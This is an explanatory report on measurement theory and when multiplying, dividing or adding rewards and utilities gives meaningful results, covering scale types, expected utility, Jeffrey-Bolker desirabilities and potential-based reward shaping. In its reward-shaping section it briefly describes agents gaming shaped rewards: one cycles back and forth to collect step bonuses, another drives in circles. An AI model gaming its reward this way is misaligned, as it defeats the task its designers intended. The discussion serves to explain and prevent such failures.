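# Multiplying and Dividing Rewards and Utilities: When the Result Is Meaningful

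## When is a calculation with measured numbers meaningful?

Measurement theory is the study of how numbers represent things such as weights, temperatures or preferences, and of which calculations with those numbers still carry information about the things. The question of which calculations are informative also comes up when people train AI systems. They often combine several scores into one by multiplying or dividing them, and the result can depend on details of the scoring that nobody meant to matter.

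Suppose a designer scores a chatbot's answers out of 10 for helpfulness and for safety, then ranks the answers by the product of the two scores. Answer A gets 2 for helpfulness and 9 for safety, a product of 18. Answer B gets 5 and 4, a product of 20, so B ranks first. Now suppose the designer adds 10 to every helpfulness score, so that the scale runs from 10 to 20. B is still 3 points more helpful than A, but A now ranks first, because its product is 12 × 9 = 108 and B's is 15 × 4 = 60.

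The answers themselves have not changed. Whether the reversal is a problem depends on whether the original zero of the helpfulness scale had a meaning. If 0 stood for an answer that helps nobody, adding 10 discarded that information, and the designer should not have done it. If 0 was just the lowest score on the form, neither ranking is better founded than the other.

Developers do multiply scores in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes part of the training of GPT-5, OpenAI's language model. Each answer to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model learns from the product *h* × *s*. An answer that severely violates the content policy gets *s* = 0, so the product is 0 however helpful the answer is. Where it gives the formula, the paper explains what *s* = 0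 and *s* = 1 mean. It describes *h* more loosely, as a degree of helpfulness, and it is less clear what *h* = 0 means or whether an answer scoring 0.8 is twice as helpful as one scoring 0.4.

This report uses several terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. An agent is a system that acts step by step, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. At each step, a reward function gives the agent a number called the reward. The return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training aims to make the return large. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a reward model, a trained network that scores outputs and that developers usually fit to human comparisons of pairs of outputs.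 A utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. The next section covers what kind of scale utilities lie on.

### Measurement as a map from things to numbers

*Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) gives a recipe for turning a person's preference ranking, without ties, into numbers. The first item gets any positive number *r*. The second gets *r* + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first, and *r*/2 otherwise. A third item that falls between the two gets their average, and so on down the list. For example, if someone prefers coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, tea might get 1, coffee 1.5 and cocoa 1.25. Only the order of these numbers reflects the person's preferences. Cocoa's number is exactly halfway between the other two because the recipe takes an average, not because of how much the person likes cocoa.

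Measurement theorists describe the recipe as a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map, from things to numbers. Preserving structure means that a relation holds between some things exactly when the matching relation holds between their numbers. An observer must be able to check the relations between the things, such as whether one rod is longer than another or whether a person prefers coffee to tea. The numbers come with relations such as "greater than" and operations such as addition. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this idea to AI systems, where the relation is "at least as capable as" and a capability score should preserve it. Perrier complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory and that its results are hard to compare across studies.

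Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, organise the subject around two problems. The representation problem is to prove that a map of the right kind exists whenever the observable relations satisfy certain conditions. Such a proof is called a representation theorem. For a ranking, the conditions are that the preferences form a consistent order. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences. For weight, the relations come from a pan balance, and objects can be combined by putting them on the same pan. One condition is that adding the same object to both pans never changes which side is heavier. If all the conditions hold, there is a map *f* that assigns the combination of objects *a* and *b* the number *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

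The other problem is uniqueness, which is to determine what other maps would work equally well if one such map exists. For the ranking of drinks, any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives another map that works. The uniqueness theorem for weight is far more restrictive. Any two maps that fit the balance differ only by a positive multiple, as kilograms and pounds do, so we can choose only the unit.

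These two lines of work developed separately. According to Diez's *A Hundred Years of Numbers* (1997), Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell studied the conditions under which numbers can represent a quantity but ignored alternative representations, while the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by their permitted transformations but did not ask what facts the scales represented. Suppes joined the two in a 1951 paper. On the resulting view, a scale's type depends on facts about the things measured, so no one can determine it from the numbers alone.

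The same facts about the pan balance, however, also have a multiplicative representation. If we replace every weight *x* by e^*x*, putting two objects on one pan corresponds to multiplying their numbers. Diez points out that there is no formal reason to prefer the additive version; people choose it for simplicity and out of habit. The additive version has an arbitrary unit, and the multiplicative version has an arbitrary exponent instead. The scale type therefore depends both on the facts and on which numerical relations we choose to represent them. Suppes and Zinnes insist that the type can't be determined from the assigned numbers alone. For example, a column of scores between 0 and 1 could belong to almost any kind of scale.

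Rizza argues that the idea of a single structure-preserving map no longer covers all of measurement theory, because some of the theory's later results encode facts in other ways. That idea is still enough for classifying scales.

### Types of scale

An admissible transformation changes the numbers on a scale but keeps everything the scale represents, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Scale types differ in which transformations are admissible.

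| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | Statements it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | "*a* is harder than *b*"; comparisons of medians |
| Interval | *u* → *au* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in °C or °F; calendar dates | Ratios of differences; comparisons of averages |
| Difference | *u* → *u* + *b* | Logarithm of a weight | "*a* exceeds *b* by 0.3" |
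| Ratio | *u* → *au*, with *a* > 0 | Weight, length, age | "*a* weighs 1.42 times as much as *b*" |
| Absolute | None | A count; a probability | "There are 7 people in this room" |

The transformation in the interval row, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, is called a positive affine transformation. Every statement that is meaningful on an interval scale is also meaningful on a difference, ratio or absolute scale, because those scales allow only some of the changes that an interval scale allows. A statement that is meaningful on a difference scale may not be meaningful on a ratio scale, or vice versa, because a difference scale has a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, while a ratio scale has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. Taking logarithms turns a ratio scale into a difference scale. For example, switching from kilograms to grams multiplies every weight by 1,000,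 which adds 3 to its base-10 logarithm.

The same property can be measured on an interval scale or, if something outside the arithmetic fixes the zero, on a ratio scale. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because physics fixes its zero. Dates lie on an interval scale, since nothing in nature fixes the year 0, but Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, class a person's age as a ratio scale, because birth is a zero that nobody chose.

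Scores for AI systems often begin as ordinal ratings. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a typical rubric, in which a grader labels an agent's helpfulness Excellent, Good, Unsatisfactory or Poor, and the labels are converted to 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the labels give only an order, their average is unreliable. Suppose one agent gets Excellent, Unsatisfactory and Unsatisfactory on three tasks, and another gets Good, Good and Poor. The first agent has the higher average, 1.67 to 1.33. Recoding the labels as 6, 5, 1 and 0 keeps their order but changes the averages to 2.67 and 3.33, so the second agent now scores higher. The median label is Unsatisfactory for the first agent and Good for the second under either coding. To defend the average, a designer would need a reason to think the step from Poor to Unsatisfactory is as large as the step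 from Good to Excellent.

Some scales fall between the types in the table. One is what Suppes and Zinnes call a hyperordinal scale, which shows which of two differences is larger but not by how much. On such a scale, the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 could be replaced with 1, 2, 5 and 15 without losing information. A designer who can say only that one improvement is bigger than another has more than a ranking but less than an interval scale.

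### The definition of meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful when its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it.

Numerically, 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Whether one day was "twice as hot" as the other therefore depends on the scale. A ratio of differences is the same on both scales. For three days at 10, 20 and 30 °C, the rise from the second day to the third, divided by the rise from the first to the second, is (30 − 20)/(20 − 10) = 1 in Celsius and (86 − 68)/(68 − 50) = 1 in Fahrenheit. Converting between the scales has the form *u* → *au* + *b*. Subtracting one temperature from another cancels *b*, and dividing one difference by another cancels *a*. A ratio of the temperatures themselves becomes (*au* + *b*)/(*av* + *b*), where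 *b* does not cancel.

Suppes and Zinnes accept that a statement about a ratio of temperatures is unambiguously true or false if it names the scale, as in "the ratio is 2 in degrees Celsius." But they object that such a statement describes the weather relative to a completely arbitrary choice of scale. If the choice were not arbitrary, they argue, some meteorological experiment would pick out Celsius over Fahrenheit, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. This report later considers whether naming the scale is a better defense of the ratio when the numbers are a designer's own invention.

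Meaningfulness must always be tested for the whole statement, because a scale doesn't by itself determine which operations are allowed. If two days are at −5 °C and a third is at 0 °C, the sum of the first two temperatures, −10, is below the third. In Fahrenheit, the sum is 23 + 23 = 46, which is above 32. Comparing a sum of two temperatures with a single temperature is therefore meaningless. But comparing the average for January with the average for February is meaningful, even though it involves adding about sixty temperatures, because dividing by the number of days leaves the same added constant, *b*, on each side. Statements about measurements on a ratio scale can also be meaningless. With three objects of 1 kg each, the combined weight of the first two exceeds the square of the third's weight, since 2 > 1, but in grams, 2,000 does not exceed 1,000,000.

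### Changing two scales separately or together

Most of the calculations in this report involve two scales, so it matters whether the scales can be changed separately. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) applies an admissible transformation to each scale independently. Its main example is the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. If one person's index is higher than another's with weights in kilograms and heights in metres, it is still higher in grams and inches, because each change of unit multiplies both people's indices by the same factor. The same reasoning covers a product of two ratio-scale quantities, because changing the units multiplies every product by the same two factors, one for each unit.

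Comparisons of people's weight plus height can depend on the units. A person of 60 kg and 1.80 m has a sum of 61.8, and a person of 61 kg and 1.60 m has a sum of 62.6. If height is measured in centimetres, the sums are 240 and 221, so the order reverses. This happens because the units of weight and height can be changed independently. The width and height of a box are both lengths, so anyone who switches to centimetres will normally switch for both, and the order of the sums stays the same.

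Averaging several judges' figures raises the same issue. If one judge measures the improvement in animals' health by weight gain and another by height gain, the choice of units can change which of two animals has the higher arithmetic mean. Roberts and colleagues show that ranking by the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* figures, does not depend on the units, provided that every judge's figures lie on a ratio scale. Multiplying is therefore safer than adding here, unless someone can also move a judge's zero, as happened to the designer at the start of this section.

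Changing the unit of one quantity sometimes requires changing the unit of another. Two litres of a liquid with a density of 1.5 kg per litre weigh 3 kg. If we convert only the weight to grams, the equation "weight equals volume times density" becomes false. Density is by definition weight divided by volume, so we must also convert it, to 1,500 g per litre, and the equation then holds. Suppes and Zinnes distinguish transformations that we can make to a derived quantity alone from those that need a matching change elsewhere. If we ignored this link and rescaled every quantity independently, we would have to call much of physics meaningless.

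Conjoint measurement links two scales in a less familiar way. Luce and Suppes illustrate it with a reward whose appeal depends on its size and on the delay before it arrives. If people's choices among such rewards satisfy certain conditions, size and delay can each be given a scale so that adding the two numbers ranks the rewards in the observed order. The two scales share a unit but have separate zeros. A change of unit must therefore multiply both by the same positive factor *r*, while each may shift by its own constant. Every sum is then multiplied by *r* and gains the same total constant, so the order of the sums stays the same. It would be wrong to test whether the sum is meaningful by rescaling only one of the scales.

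Even the claim that *y* is proportional to *x* depends on the scales. It is meaningful when both are measured on ratio scales, because a change of units changes only the constant of proportionality. On interval scales, the claim can be true before a permitted change of scale and false after it. If two objects have (*x*, *y*) values of (1, 2) and (2, 4), then *y* = 2*x* for both. Interval scales allow adding 1 to every value, which gives (2, 3) and (3, 5). The ratios of *y* to *x* are then 3/2 and 5/3, so *y* is no longer proportional to *x*.

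The designer with the two forms therefore needs to know whether changing the helpfulness scores would require changing the safety scores. It probably would not, because the scores come from separate forms whose zeros were chosen separately.

### Meaningless, false and useless statements

A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1,000 times what it was a year ago", which is meaningful because it is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit. It could even be useful, as a sign that somebody recorded a weight wrongly. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" may well be true in Celsius, but it is meaningless because it would then be false in Fahrenheit.

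Passing the test also doesn't make a comparison informative. Comparing the body mass index of a boy and a girl of 12 is meaningful, but Roberts and colleagues judge it not useful, because body fat at that age differs between the sexes. An athlete's index can be high because of muscle. Comparisons would be just as meaningful if the formula divided weight by the cube of height, or by its 500th power, so the choice of the square has to be justified on other grounds, in this case by how bodies grow. The same is true of rewards. If helpfulness and safety are both on ratio scales, a ranking by *h* × *s* stays the same under every change of unit. A ranking by *h* × *s*^500 does too, although a 1% lower safety score then reduces an answer's product by more than 99%.

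## What does a utility number fix?

A designer who creates a 10-point scale for helpfulness also chooses where its zero falls. Utilities are less arbitrary, because a theorem derives them from a person's preferences among gambles and shows how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. The theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* first appeared in 1944.

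### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. An outcome that is certain to happen counts as a lottery too. The theorem applies when a person ranks all the lotteries over some set of outcomes and the ranking satisfies four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r* also prefers *p* to *r*. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem, gives the usual defence of transitivity, which is that a trader could offer someone with circular preferences a series of swaps that each look like an improvement but together leave them worse off.

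Independence concerns lotteries that share a part. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain it in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* with a biased coin. If two arrangements use the same coin and give the same lottery on heads, a person should rank the arrangements by what they give on tails. Continuity says that if someone ranks C above B and B above A, they find some lottery between C and A exactly as good as getting B for certain.

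If the ranking satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. By the same theorem, another function represents the same preferences in this way exactly when it has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0. Utilities are therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius.

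Real preferences may not satisfy the axioms. Li calls completeness an idealisation, since people sometimes can't compare two options. Li also cites the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that seems to violate independence. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices by giving up completeness rather than independence.

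Continuity fails for anyone who regards some outcome as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. Shakerinava and colleagues study this case because a designer might want safety to have absolute priority. A single utility number cannot represent such preferences. They require a list of numbers for each outcome, and two lotteries are ranked by the first number on which they differ. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes continuity.

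### How gambles determine the numbers

Suppose the utilities 1, 2 and 4 represent someone's preferences over outcomes A, B and C. A gamble that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise has an expected utility of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. This equals B's utility of 2 when *p* is 1/3. The person is therefore indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of C with A otherwise. We could discover this by offering them gambles, without knowing the utilities.

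Proofs of the theorem reverse this reasoning. The proof in *Measure of Morality* (2025) matches each outcome to a gamble, between the best and worst outcomes, that the person finds equally good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In the example, A gets 0, B gets 1/3 and C gets 1. Independence then allows us to replace any outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. If a lottery gives equal chances of B and C, replacing B with a 1/3 chance of C, and otherwise A, raises the total chance of C to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 = 2/3. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of C, and the person prefers the lottery with the greater chance.

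This also explains why exactly two choices are free. We can give A and C any numbers, provided C's is larger, but B's number must then lie a third of the way from A's to C's. If A is 13 and C is 22, B must be 16. These are the original utilities after the change 3*u* + 10. The table compares them with the original numbers and their squares.

| | Original: 1, 2, 4 | 3*u* + 10: 13, 16, 22 | Squares: 1, 4, 16 |
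|---|---|---|---|
| C/B | 2 | 1.375 | 4 |
| (C − B)/(B − A) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of C (against A) that matches B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The ratio C/B depends on where we put the zero, so it carries no information about the person. The ratio of differences does carry information, because it determines the matching chance in the last row, which is 1/(1 + *r*) when the ratio is *r*.

Squaring keeps the order of the outcomes but changes the preferences among gambles. Someone with utilities 1, 4 and 16 would give up B for any chance of C above 1/5, so they are more willing to take risks than the original person. The result also depends on which of the equally good versions of the original person's utilities we square. Squaring 13, 16 and 22 gives 169, 256 and 484, and the threshold becomes 87/315, or about 0.28.

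Researchers often fix the scale by convention. Helzner, who measures how closely language models' choices follow expected utility, gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. On that scale B is 1/3 and C is 1, so C's utility is three times B's. This ratio is meaningful because, with A at zero, it equals (C − A)/(B − A). But it depends on A as well as B and C, so it changes if the worst outcome does. Suppose the study adds an outcome D that would have a utility of −2 on the original scale. D becomes the new zero, and A, B and C become 1/2, 2/3 and 1. C's utility is now only 1.5 times B's, although the person's preferences among A, B and C haven't changed. Helzner accepts that the convention doesn't make results comparable between studies with different sets of outcomes.

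### Multiplying a utility by a probability

Expected utility multiplies utilities by probabilities, so some products that involve utilities must be legitimate. They are legitimate because probabilities lie on an absolute scale and the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1. If we replace every utility *u*ᵢ with *au*ᵢ + *b*, the expected utility becomes

Σ *p*ᵢ(*au*ᵢ + *b*) = *a* Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b* Σ *p*ᵢ = *a* Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*.

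The constant *b* adds the same amount to every lottery's expected utility, so the order of any two lotteries stays the same. For example, an even chance of C or A has an expected utility of 2.5 on the original scale, compared with 2 for B. On the second scale it still ranks higher, with 17.5 compared with 16.

Comparisons that use a single product *p* · *u*, however, can change with the scale. Half of C's utility is 2 on the original scale, the same as B's utility. On the second scale, half of C's utility is 11 and B's is 16. The shift of 10 added only 5 to the product because the calculation left out the other half of the probability. Treating *p* · *u* as the value of a gamble assumes that the gamble's other outcome has a utility of zero, but on an interval scale we can assign zero to any outcome.

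Multiplying a probability by a difference in utility is safe. Suppose the person already has A. B is then an improvement of 1 on the original scale and 3 on the second, and C is an improvement of 3 and 9. On both scales, a 1/3 chance of C's improvement equals B's improvement. The remaining 2/3 chance adds nothing because it leaves the person with A. The calculation would be wrong if losing the gamble led to something other than A.

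### Is other arithmetic a "type error"?

In *Pinpointing Utility* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, nyan_sandwich argues that the only valid operations on utilities are comparing them and taking their expected value, and that anything else is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. The post's examples include treating a negative utility as bad in itself and comparing one person's utility with another's. The theorem covers one person at a time, so multiplying several people's utilities needs further assumptions.

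The post's main example is the value of spending a day as a whale. A utility of "10.3" on some scale is meaningless by itself. But we can subtract the utility of a normal day from the utility of the whale day, then divide by how much a tasty sandwich improves a normal day. If the result is 500, the person is indifferent between a sandwich for certain and a 1/500 chance of being a whale for the day. This doesn't mean they would swap the whale day for 500 sandwiches, since they would soon tire of them.

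We can combine such figures by dividing them. Suppose the person also finds the sandwich exactly as good as a 30% chance of sun in place of the usual rain. A guaranteed sunny day is then as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale, because 1/500 divided by 0.3 is 1/150. The division is valid because losing either gamble leaves the person with the same normal day.

One commenter objected that the ban on looking at magnitudes defeats the purpose of utilities, because finding out whether a 1/400 chance of a whale day is better than a sandwich requires multiplying the size of a utility by 1/400. Another commenter replied that the calculation must also include what happens in the other 399/400 of cases, and that the real mistake is to compare a utility with a fixed number such as 0. That comparison is harmless only if 0 is the utility of an outcome under consideration.

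The reply is correct, but it shows that the rule in *Pinpointing Utility* is too strict as worded. The post itself subtracts utilities and divides the differences. Suppes and Zinnes's test of meaningfulness is a better rule. It permits ratios of differences, which we can translate into preferences among gambles, and it rules out doubling a utility. Jonathan Barzilai goes further than the post and claims that utility theory permits no arithmetic.

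### "Degrees utility"

People who discuss utilities informally often measure them in "utils". *Terminology suggestion* (2013), another forum post, recommends "degrees utility" instead. "Utils" sounds like an amount of stuff that we can add up or double, whereas people are used to the idea that temperatures in degrees don't work like that.

A weighted sum of utilities is itself a utility only if the weights sum to 1. If *x* and *y* are utilities, then (*x* + *y*)/2 and 2*y* − *x* are also utilities, but *x* + *y* and 3*x* are not. The rule came up in reply to a commenter who said that adding utilities is routine, since the formula for expected utility does it. The commenter reasoned that a probability has no units, so a utility multiplied by a probability should still be a utility, and the formula adds several of these products. The sum in that formula is a utility because the probabilities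 sum to 1.

For the person in the earlier example, three times A's utility is 3, which is more than B's utility of 2. If we subtract 2 from every utility, A's becomes −1 and B's becomes 0, so three times A's utility is now less than B's. By contrast, 2*u*(B) − *u*(A) is 3 on the original scale and 32 − 13 = 19 on the scale 3*u* + 10. These are the same level of utility, since 3 × 3 + 10 = 19. The person would be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or an outcome at that level.

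The objector then argued that people who add utilities usually have differences in mind, such as the utility of having a banana over not having one. The other side agreed that differences can be added. Similarly, we can add two durations but not two dates. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "utility" refers to, and anyone who adds or multiplies utilities can avoid this disagreement by stating the baseline.

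Other commenters disliked the term "degrees utility" itself. It could encourage a different mistake, that of comparing two people's utilities the way we compare two objects' temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit. (The response was that "utils" has the same fault.) The word "degrees" also doesn't reliably prevent the original mistake, since some people make it with temperatures too. One commenter suggested writing "50 + C utils", where C is an unknown constant, as in calculus. This is clumsy, but it makes the arbitrary zero visible.

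A change to the utilities in the theorem must do more than preserve the order of the outcomes, as squaring them showed, although another comment claimed otherwise. Preserving the order is enough for some utility functions in economics, such as those in models of how a shopper divides a known budget between two goods. Those models involve no risk, so the utilities are ordinal and even a ratio of differences is meaningless.

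### When probabilities can change too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given. If we have to infer both beliefs and utilities from a person's choices, the two are hard to separate, as Helzner found in simulations. Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other. Adding gambles with stated probabilities made the utilities recoverable in principle, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%.

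In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the two can cancel exactly. According to Bradley (2007), Jeffrey developed the theory with the help of Ethan Bolker and considered it one of his two most important ideas. A person in this theory ranks events, such as "it rains" or "I take the left path". Each event E has a probability *P*(E) and a desirability *V*(E), which is the utility the person expects if E happens. If E and F can't both happen, the desirability of "E or F" is an average weighted by probability:

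*V*(E or F) = [*P*(E)*V*(E) + *P*(F)*V*(F)] / [*P*(E) + *P*(F)].

Von Neumann and Morgenstern can ask the person about a gamble between C and A with any probabilities, but Jeffrey can ask only about events to which the person already assigns some probability, so we learn less from the answers.

*Probability is real and value is complex*, a post by Abram Demski based on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and Vladimir Nesov, explains geometrically what remains open. Let *Q*(E) be the product *P*(E)*V*(E). The formula above then simplifies to *Q*(E or F) = *Q*(E) + *Q*(F), and probabilities add in the same way. If we plot each event as a point with coordinates (*P*, *Q*), its desirability *Q*/*P* is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. We can now mix the two coordinates:

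*Q*′ = *aQ* + *bP* and *P*′ = *cQ* + *dP*.

The new coordinates still add up correctly for events that exclude each other. Dividing one by the other gives the new desirability, which is a fractional linear transformation of the old one:

*V*′ = (*aV* + *b*)/(*cV* + *d*), with *P*′ = *P*(*cV* + *d*).

The new numbers represent the same preferences under three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be greater than 0, or the ranking of events would reverse or all events would tie. Second, *cV* + *d* must be greater than 0 for every event with a positive probability, so that its new probability is also positive. Third, *cV* + *d* must equal 1 for the certain event, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. If *c* is 0, then *d* is 1, the probabilities don't change, and the formula reduces to *aV* + *b*.

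For example, suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and the same utilities as before. Let *a* = 3/2, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/4 and *d* = 1/2, so that *V*′ = 6*V*/(*V* + 2).

| Event | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 | 2 |
| A or B | 3/4 | 1.33 | 5/8 | 2.4 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 3 |
| A or C | 3/4 | 2 | 3/4 | 3 |
| B or C | 1/2 | 3 | 5/8 | 3.6 |
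| C | 1/4 | 4 | 3/8 | 4 |

Both descriptions rank the events in the same order, with B tied with "A or C". But the ratio (C − B)/(B − A) is 2 in the first description, where "A or C" amounts to a 1/3 chance of C, and 1 in the second, where it amounts to a 1/2 chance. The second person is more cautious about risk but more optimistic about getting C, and these differences cancel in every comparison of events.

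A commenter on Demski's post gives a similar example with money. One person's utility is the amount of money *M*, and another's is the more cautious *M*/(1 + *M*). If the second person considers each outcome 1 + *M* times as likely as the first does, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the two rank events the same way.

Here, as with *p* · *u*, comparisons of the product *P* · *V* can depend on which description we use. A and B both have a product of 1/2 in the first description. If we add 1 to every desirability and leave the probabilities unchanged, A's product becomes 1 and B's becomes 3/4.

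A comparison of two ratios of differences does survive the transformation. The ratio (C − B)/(B − A) gives the odds of A against C at which the gamble matches B. In the table, these odds fall from 2 to 1, and the matching odds for "B or C" fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Both halve because the transformation multiplies all odds of A against C by the same factor, so the first ratio divided by the second is 4 in either description. Mathematicians call this quantity a cross-ratio, and every fractional linear transformation preserves it. A cross-ratio requires four desirabilities, whereas a meaningful ratio requires three utilities on an interval scale and two weights on a ratio scale.

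Some readers of the post doubted that the transformed numbers should be called probabilities. In Demski's example, a traveller thinks two worlds are equally likely. In one, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In the other, left is worth −0.5 and right 0.5. The traveller prefers left, which is worth 0.25 on average, while right is worth −0.25. Rotating the points by 30 degrees doesn't change that preference, but the traveller's choice now seems to be evidence about which world is real. Given that they go left, the probability of the world where left is bad rises from 1/2 to about 3/4. One commenter asked how choosing a path could become correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this was strange but replied that it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, and that theories which exclude it, such as Leonard Savage's, are "cheating".

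Another commenter preferred the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which justifies probabilities as coherent degrees of belief before considering preferences. If something other than preferences fixes the probabilities, such as the published odds of a lottery, then *c* must be 0 and ratios of differences are meaningful again. *c* must also be 0 if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because otherwise *cV* + *d* would be negative for some event.

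## What do reward functions and learned reward models fix?

A person's preferences among gambles fix their utilities except for a unit and a zero. How much of a reward function is fixed depends on what it is used for. A developer who wants only the best possible policy can swap one reward function for another that has the same best policy. If training is likely to stop short of the best policy, the developer also needs the two functions to rank mediocre policies in the same order. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) therefore work out the admissible transformations for each use, meaning the changes to the reward that make no difference to that use.

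We can use the same approach to judge whether data are good enough to learn a reward from. No amount of data can distinguish two reward functions that would produce the same data. This is harmless if both would give the same result when we use them. For instance, watching an expert who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are optimal. That is enough to copy the expert, but not to learn which of two mistakes the expert would consider worse.

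### Potential shaping

The simplest change is positive scaling. If we double every reward, every policy's expected return doubles, and the policies stay in the same order.

Adding to the reward is riskier. Developers often add bonuses to guide an agent that would otherwise rarely come across the reward for finishing. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show how this can go wrong with a bicycle on a road. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If we add 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Each round trip then gives 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than one that rides to the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving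 away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point.

The problem disappears if we also subtract 3 for every step away from the goal. A round trip then costs 2, as it did before we added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides present, proved a general version of this. We choose any function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, we add

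*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to its reward. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

This works because the additions cancel along any trajectory, the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through. Each intermediate state's potential is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. After *n* steps, only γ^*n* Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the task is discounted and never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task can end, every final state must have a potential of 0, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Otherwise, the agent would get a bonus for ending in a state with a potential of 5, for example. Every trajectory from *s*₀ then loses exactly Φ(*s*₀), so the additions don't change how policies rank.

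Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if we know nothing about a task's rewards or where its actions lead, potential differences are the only additions to the reward guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

Shaping does change what a state appears to be worth. If we set the potential of each state to the best return available from it, then after shaping the best return from every state is 0, as Klassen points out. So if shaping is acceptable for our use of the reward, it is meaningless to say that one state is worth twice as much as another. But shaping lowers the return of every action in a state by the same Φ(*s*), so it doesn't change how much return an agent gives up by taking some action instead of the best one. This loss is always 0 for the best action, so only the unit is arbitrary, and the loss lies on a ratio scale. It is therefore meaningful to say that one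 mistake loses twice as much return as another.

The guarantee covers a potential that stays the same throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that revise the bonus as the agent learns. If a state's potential drops from 5 to 3 while the agent is there, the agent gains 5 on arriving and loses only 3 on leaving, so it keeps 2 units of reward that have nothing to do with the task. The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best policies. Developers shape rewards because the choice of potential affects that speed.

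### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant to every reward can reverse the order of two policies, because the agent collects the constant once per step and the policies may take different numbers of steps. The same kind of change never matters for utilities, where it replaces *u* with *u* + *b*.

Suppose one policy finishes a task in two steps with a reward of −1 per step, and another takes five steps with a reward of −0.5 per step. Without discounting, their returns are −2 and −2.5, so the shorter policy is better. If we add 1 to every reward, the returns become 2 × 0 = 0 and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the longer policy is better.

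In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank. With a discount factor γ below 1, it adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. If γ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, every policy gains 10. The ranking also stays the same when every episode lasts the same number of steps.

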